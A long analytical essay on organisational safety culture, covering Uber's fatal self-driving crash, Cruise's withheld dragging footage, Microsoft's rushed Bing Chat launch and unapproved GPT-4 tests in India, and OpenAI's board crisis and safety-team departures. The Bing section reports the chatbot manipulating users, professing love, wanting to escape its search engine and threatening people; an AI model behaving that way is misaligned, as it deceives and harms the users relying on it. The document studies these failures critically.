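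Uber could have checked whether its operators were paying attention, because it had cameras facing them. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Yet Uber's disciplinary rules, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, prescribed dismissal for any physical use of a phone while operating a test car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, which it judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory does not easily explain this neglect, because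 Uber could already measure attention.

Uber should have expected its operators' attention to lapse. People are poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued that the company had become complacent too, and had removed the second operator because everything was going so well. This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, except that Uber removed the second operator in a single decision rather than by small steps.

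Uber also knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, a hazard its software could not predict. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies on a closed course. The training staff and the engineers may not have been talking to each other, or the engineers may have been relying on the operator to make up for what the software could not do. Either way, someone needed to ask whether one distracted operator could leave the car with no working protection.

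Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety division, no formal safety plan, and no one whose main job was operational safety. It had a technical team for system safety, but the head of operations also served as safety manager and had no experience in safety management. The same person therefore had to run the tests and judge whether they were safe enough to run.

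The NTSB's final account gives false alarms and radar interference as the reasons for the braking limits. It does not describe pressure from managers to show executives or passengers a smooth ride, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017. Fortune (2018) did report that, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber had disabled Volvo's braking to reduce "erratic behavior", and the software was designed to avoid abrupt movements.

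### Responsibility for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

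The forensic consultancy Visual Expert found this division surprising because the NTSB accepted that people monitor automation badly. If lapses of attention are predictable, a company that relies on one person's attention has made a design error. The objection is fair, but watching a television show goes well beyond an ordinary lapse, and Uber had posters near the drivers' lounge telling drivers not to use their phones. Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the actions of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", which is closer to the critics' view.

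The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was sentenced to three years' supervised probation. Only the operator received a criminal penalty, though the NTSB had traced much of the danger to decisions made above her.

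### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. When it resumed testing that December, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a car with this software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

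Within nine months of the crash, Uber also got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. The technical obstacle was therefore real but solvable, and Uber could have kept a second operator in the car while it worked on a solution.

Uber set up a safety department separate from the engineers and testers, led by people with long experience in safety management. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Uber also began a formal safety management system, which it expected to finish by 2024. But it sold its self-driving group to Aurora, a rival developer, in December 2020, so the new safety organisation never had to manage a large test programme. The crash and the pandemic, which had badly hurt Uber's ride business, were both likely reasons for the sale.

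### Cruise and the missing facts

Cruise's best-known failure came after a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts that the robotaxi then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

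Regulators needed to know about the dragging, because the robotaxi had caused that part of her injuries by itself. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that staff had played or tried to play a full video in their briefings the next day. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, internet problems stopped the video from playing properly in three meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting media reports that their car had caused the original accident. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them.

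California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. By early 2024, chief executive Kyle Vogt and other senior figures had left, and Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops. Fortune (2024) reported that the company faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. The lost permit, departures and job cuts probably mattered far more than the fine. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

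*Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. However, Cruise's own board had hired the firm, according to *Cruise's Handling of the October Incident* (Ziniti, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission is a reason to treat the law firm's more lenient conclusion about intent with caution.

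### What an independent investigation can establish

The NTSB is independent of Uber and can subpoena evidence. Its investigators could check what people told them against records from several sources. The operator said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that the television program was playing. Without those records, investigators might have blamed the tablet. People who call for similar investigations of AI incidents want outsiders to have this kind of access.

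The NTSB still depended on Uber for some of its evidence. Uber and Volvo were formal parties to the investigation, and Uber's head of system safety was in the group that gathered facts about Uber's operations. Uber also supplied the driving system's data and a playback of the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Investigators may need such help when only the developer fully understands its software. Volvo, whose interests differed from Uber's, gave them a second source of technical expertise.

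There is strong evidence that specific decisions made the crash more likely. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and an attentive operator would probably have prevented it. A second operator might also have helped, but nobody can test what that person would have noticed.

The evidence that culture caused those decisions is weaker. The NTSB compared Uber's practices with the parts of a standard safety management system, found many missing, and attributed the gaps to a poor safety culture. But the gaps were also its main evidence that the culture was poor, so the explanation is partly circular. The NTSB also cited Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy as a sign of poor culture, though it ruled out operator impairment as a factor in the crash. It did not measure staff attitudes before the crash or compare Uber systematically with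 developers that had not had a fatal crash. Cruise's use of a second operator suggests it was more cautious on that point, but its conduct in 2023 shows that one such practice is weak evidence about a company as a whole.

Regulation could also have changed the outcome without changing Uber's culture. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan before testing with an operator in the car. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance that called for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. Its permits were voluntary, but by late 2019 every developer testing there had two people in the car.

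## Microsoft and OpenAI: the release of Bing Chat

Microsoft announced an AI chatbot for its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and within days users were publishing its hostile and manipulative replies. OpenAI had built the underlying model. Both companies had a part in judging whether Bing Chat was safe, whereas at Uber one person both ran the road tests and judged their safety. Microsoft and OpenAI also had different schedules and faced different risks.

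### The partnership and its safety board

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab and took a large investment from Microsoft in 2019. It trains its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft uses those models in its own products. In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that a further investment would effectively give Microsoft control of OpenAI until the lab had repaid the money plus a profit. Its reporter Jeremy Kahn described this as OpenAI "lending the company to Microsoft".

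Microsoft also had some power over OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any rival that came closer to safely building human-level AI, and to help that rival instead. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, says that Dario Amodei, then a safety leader at OpenAI, made this promise his main safety demand in the 2019 deal, but found as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto OpenAI merging with such a rival.

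In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft described the process in a statement of its AI safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff then documented the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. After the joint review, Microsoft ran its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and instructions and measure their effect.

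The statement's description of the board does not cover what would happen if one company went ahead without approval. This omission mattered because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. NASA's internal safety office had a similar weakness, since its budget came from the organisation it was supposed to check.

### The tests in India

Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to Microsoft, OpenAI shared its next model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began working out how to build it into Bing.

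Users were complaining well before the launch. Fortune (2023) found a complaint dated November 23, 2022, which was 76 days before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Semafor quoted a post on a Microsoft forum in which a user in India reported that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the product was, and asked whether the post concerned "a Bing issue".

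Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. Users had complained openly, so fear does not explain this failure. Their complaints went to someone who could not recognise them as test results, and Parakhin then took the lack of reports as evidence that the chatbot worked. Edmondson's hospital research is a reason to distrust that inference, though the staff she studied kept quiet out of fear.

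The Decoder concluded more harshly that Microsoft knew about the flaws from its tests in India and Indonesia and released the chatbot quickly anyway. The forum posts show only that the information had reached Microsoft and, if Parakhin's account is true, it had not reached the people running the launch. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but thought they should have expected trouble. In 2016, Microsoft had released another chatbot on Twitter and taken it offline within 24 hours, after it began posting racist abuse.

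### The launch and the Sydney replies

Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to move quickly. Google dominated web search, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had shown how many people wanted to ask a chatbot questions. Google announced its own chatbot the day before Microsoft's event.

First impressions were good. A Fortune reporter at the event asked Bing to plan a three-day trip to New Orleans, and it produced a schedule with travel times between stops, although some other answers seemed gimmicky. Requests like these resemble ordinary searches and end after a few exchanges, but the worst behaviour appeared in longer conversations.

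The best-known of these conversations lasted about two hours. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was not happily married. The conversation left him "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). Other users received threats. These replies were a serious fault in a product that Microsoft was offering as a source of reliable answers, though they do not show that the chatbot had feelings or plans.

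Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft later explained that such limits reduce "conversational drift". A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one strange answer makes another more likely. Ending the conversation early stops strange answers from building up.

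Microsoft tested Bing Chat before releasing it. The company said in a 2023 statement that its staff and OpenAI's had carried out extensive red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and that experts then attacked the Bing application itself over numerous rounds. Other testers looked for problems that might arise in innocent use. Microsoft also built new measures of harmful content, answers unsupported by the search results, and "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions. None of these obviously measures whether a chatbot turns hostile or clingy over a long conversation. The statement does not give the length of the test conversations or the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers missed this behaviour or saw it and thought it tolerable.

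Microsoft had opened the new Bing to a limited group at first, and a spokesperson told Semafor that the company was still testing it and collecting feedback. The gradual release allowed Microsoft to add the five-turn limit before most people had access. But Microsoft also used members of the public to find a fault that users in India had already described.

### The missing approval

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that some colleagues believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. GPT-4 was the model OpenAI had shared in 2022. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer also suggested that the lack of detail was due to agreements with OpenAI that prevented employees from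 saying more.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from the joint safety board and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the tests from an employee. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied that the company had bypassed the board, but Microsoft later confirmed it.

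The confirmation makes Microsoft's statements of February 2023 look incomplete. Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models". That may have been true of the feature when testing began, but it would have led readers to think nobody in India had been using the new model. It is still uncertain which model produced the replies in the forum complaints, since Microsoft had tested more than one in India.

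Microsoft's 2023 statement lists GPT-4 among the models that the joint board had reviewed. This is consistent with the later confirmation if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the tests in India had started. The missing approval for those tests therefore does not prove that the public launch in February also lacked approval. Microsoft might not have considered a small trial a release, but it described the rule as covering a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and members of the public were using the model in this trial.

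Helen Toner, another former director, said in 2024 that chief executive Sam Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* concluded that this could be serious, but that she gave no details and no evidence beyond her own word. The missing approval in India fits her complaint that directors could not tell how well the processes worked, but it does not show that Altman misled them about the approval.

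Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a separate incident under oath in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict did not settle whether Murati's account was right. If it was, OpenAI, like Microsoft, was willing to bypass a safety review.

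### Why the chatbot misbehaved, and why Microsoft released it

The model's training is the most direct explanation for the replies. Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. Altman has said that by November 2022 OpenAI had "long since finished training GPT-4" and was planning a gradual release. If anything was unfinished, it was probably the later training that shapes a model's manner. Some outside commentators speculated that OpenAI had given Microsoft the model without this training and that Microsoft had done its own. That would explain why Bing Chat behaved so differently from ChatGPT, but the instructions Microsoft gave the model, or the model's access to search results, might also explain it.

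Even if the guess is right, it doesn't explain why Microsoft released the result. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly. According to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* repeat the same story, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence. OpenAI also had its own product to protect, because a successful Bing would compete with ChatGPT, but its warning described the fault that users later found.

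The warning is the best evidence that haste affected the launch. The five-turn limit is further evidence, because Microsoft was able to add it within weeks. Microsoft could have launched with the limit, or spent longer testing long conversations, at the risk of letting Google get ahead. But haste is not a complete explanation, because the first known complaint came eleven weeks before the launch, which was enough time to investigate it if someone had passed it to the right team.

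Poor transfer of knowledge between the companies may have made things worse. The *Journal* also reported that few teams at Microsoft could see the model's inner workings. Conway's argument about missing communication paths applies because OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained the model, while Microsoft's engineers were building the product around it. Limited access would have made the behaviour harder to understand and correct, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to notice it, since anyone at Microsoft with access to the chatbot could have had a two-hour conversation with it.

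There is therefore stronger evidence about Microsoft's decision to release Bing Chat than about what caused the chatbot's replies. Microsoft went ahead despite a warning from OpenAI and complaints from users. There is no similar evidence that the joint board would have prevented the Sydney episode if Microsoft had waited for its approval before testing in India. A review might have led to longer test conversations, or the board might have relied on the measures Microsoft was already using.

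### The partnership since 2023

In its 2023 statement, Microsoft said it expected the joint review process to evolve. The companies rewrote their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI finished converting to a public benefit corporation. The new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue the most advanced AI alone or with other partners, which made the companies' rivalry more open.

It is unclear whether the joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board still reviews releases. Microsoft described its own product review as independent of the board's, so Microsoft's review could continue alone. Without the board, OpenAI's safety staff would have no formal part in deciding when Microsoft releases one of their models to the public.

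## OpenAI: the board, the safety teams and the change of structure

Tasha McCauley, the OpenAI director who learned from an employee about Microsoft's unapproved tests in India, sat on a board with unusual powers. It ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, owed no duty to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed him, then reinstated him four days later. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left over the following year, and in 2025 the company replaced the structure that had given the board its powers.

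### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn money up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit.

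Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. OpenAI put warnings like this in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The law professor Peter Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the board could also declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, which would end Microsoft's right to use its technology from then on.

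Investors had little formal power. Microsoft had put in more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?* But OpenAI attracted employees with "startup-like equity", which gave them a financial reason to care about the company's market value, even though the directors were free to ignore it. OpenAI also trained its models on Microsoft's computers and could not run for long without its largest investor.

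### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman.

Until that day the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. A majority required four votes, so the outsiders could not have acted without Sutskever. He testified about his part in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors had left and most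 of those remaining were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought dismissal was appropriate. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Although Sutskever was a co-founder and a director, he did not feel able to raise his concerns openly. Whether or not he was right about Altman, this is strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders had difficulty sharing bad news with one another.

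The memo's evidence was thinner than its length suggests, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought about the joint Deployment Safety Board. The complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo and appears to refer to the incident Murati later described at Musk's trial. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had eventually gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view.

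Toner gave a broader account at the trial in 2026. She testified that the directors dismissed Altman because of a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

### How the board lost

Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) cited a report that three senior researchers were also leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, whose team evaluated AI risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Good Morning America reports that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and Altman to return, and that Microsoft announced it had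 hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer follows from OpenAI's original design, in which the purpose was for AGI to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end. Brockman had made a similar point. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying that the true mission was for AGI to go well, not for OpenAI to build it. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

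That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by seven former OpenAI leaders, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. He did not know who made the first approach. On a call with the board, he said, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. This account is one participant's memory, given in response to questions from OpenAI's own lawyer. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, but Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from taking over a competitor.

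Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to reinstate him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Sutskever had expressed regret and voted for Altman's return, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

The directors still had all the legal powers they had used on the first day. They could appoint another chief executive, and the staff letter could not force them to resign. But they needed employees willing to work under the new chief executive, and they needed computers that belonged to Microsoft. The staff had turned against them, and Microsoft had offered Altman a job. The offer also made a mass departure more credible, because it gave employees an obvious place to go that already had computing power.

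The employees' equity gave them a financial reason to want the company to survive, but nobody knows how many signed the letter for that reason and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or because their colleagues were signing. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later left saying that no AI company was ready for AGI, was among the first to sign. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity that weekend. Microsoft's role is better documented, since its offer was public and OpenAI depended on its computers.

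The dismissal might have held if the board had handled it better. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, and he blamed the board's inexperience for the rushed process. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo and told employees what they found. This might have kept more of the staff on their side, but it would not have given OpenAI another supplier of computing power.

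### The law firm's review and Musk's trial

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review of the dismissal and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the former board. It found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, although their original announcement had described "a deliberative review process".

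WilmerHale's review found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but this leaves open whether the accusations were true. The review also concluded that the board had accurately stated its reasons, one of which was his lack of candour. According to Tech Brew's summary of *The New Yorker*'s investigation, the review produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers assessed Sutskever's memo.

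WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development, and Taylor repeated this to reporters, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But one complaint in the memo was that Altman had been dishonest about a safety review, though the memo did not describe a dangerous product. Salib overstated the role of safety when he wrote that the board had cited a lack of trust that Altman would share "safety-relevant information". The board's announcement did not give safety as a reason for dismissing him.

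Some of these witnesses testified under oath at Musk's trial, but it did not settle whether Altman had been honest. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. After three weeks of testimony in 2026, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

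Altman rejected the testimony against him and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also argued that OpenAI had created an extremely large charity through hard work, and that its founders had wanted to prevent any one person, including Musk, from controlling AGI.

The witnesses' interests affect how much weight their evidence deserves. Musk owns a competing AI company. Sutskever valued his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He gained nothing obvious by confirming his accusations against Altman, which makes that part of his testimony more credible than his more favourable remarks about OpenAI.

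### The promise to Superalignment

A few months before the board crisis, OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing power. Researchers at a large AI company can do little without computing power, so this was a bigger commitment than creating the team alone.

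According to Tech Brew's summary, *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, rather than the promised 20%. The two percentages might not have the same base, because OpenAI was expanding quickly and 20% of its 2023 compute would be a smaller share of its later compute. But the bases would have to differ greatly to explain the whole gap, and Leike complained at the time that his team had been "struggling for compute".

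Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives is not an excuse for this shortfall. Safety research may be hard to measure, but OpenAI could easily count its computing power and decided how to allocate it. People outside the company could not see that allocation.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and folded its work into broader research.

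Salib argued that the two team leaders would have left only if OpenAI had clearly given up on supporting safety work. He reasoned that someone who feared AGI and wanted to make it safe could hardly find a better place to work, since OpenAI had the leading models and enormous resources, and that both leaders could also have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. His argument fits Leike, who gave that kind of reason himself, better than it fits Sutskever. When he left, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and he later testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

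### Departures and exit agreements

More researchers followed. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he described people "individually giving up". The estimate came from one critic, and some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not address the numbers.

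These departures could matter even if AGI was decades away because, as the same *Fortune* article points out, people working on AGI safety had developed some of the best ways to stop existing models from writing malware or producing racist text. Some prominent researchers, though, would not see the departures as much of a loss. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun all thought that fears of AGI threatening humanity were exaggerated.

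OpenAI continued to reorganise its safety work. In July 2024 it moved Madry, who had evidently returned after the board crisis, out of his senior safety role. That October it disbanded its AGI Readiness team and reassigned the members when Brundage, the team's senior adviser, resigned. Brundage said that the limits on what he could publish had become too much, but he also praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture. In April 2026, Tech Brew wrote that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, though the article named only Superalignment. When *The New Yorker* asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

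When a company closes a safety team, its members may continue their research in other groups, and working alongside the people who build a product may even give them more influence over it. But a separate team has its own leader, who can ask executives for computing power and complain publicly if they refuse, as Leike did, whereas a researcher in a product group has to persuade a manager who is preparing a launch.

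Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifetime non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements to keep equity that had already vested and was often most of their total pay. The public learned of this the day after Leike left, because Kokotajlo had refused to sign and had given details to the journalist Kelsey Piper of Vox. Altman said he had not known about the practice. The independent writer Gwern notes in *Is OpenAI OK?* that, as of July 2025, OpenAI could still stop former staff from selling their equity.

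Two months before the agreements became public, OpenAI had announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees to report concerns inside the company. But anyone who left and criticised the company could still lose a large amount of money, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied. Brundage was more hopeful in his farewell message, writing that people usually overestimate how much they would lose by raising concerns. He also acknowledged that colleagues had thanked him for speaking up because they assumed only some people could.

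### The conversion of 2025

OpenAI's investors also wanted the structure changed. The Fletcher School reports that investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 could treat the money as debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* argued that investors on this scale needed "conventional equity", and proposed turning the capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation.

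Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, warned that by default OpenAI's leaders would lose their enforceable duty to put the charitable purpose first. In 2025 OpenAI changed course and said that the nonprofit would keep control. In a statement reproduced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Taylor attributed the decision to advice from civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI still removed the cap on profits. On October 28, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the conversion was complete and that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion.

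The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in return for letting the conversion go ahead, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company must give the Foundation the staff and money it reasonably needs, and must report publicly each year on progress towards the mission. Directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, under which directors also consider shareholders' returns. However, OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions.

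The concessions also strengthened the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had created in May 2024, after dissolving Superalignment, to make recommendations. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

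Kolter's sworn account is the best evidence that OpenAI's formal oversight has affected launch decisions. He did not identify the models or the faults, or say how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee prevented any harm. But the committee appears to have succeeded where the old board failed, perhaps because it demanded smaller changes. Executives can delay a model by a few weeks without employees resigning or investors taking sides, whereas dismissing Altman threatened the whole company.

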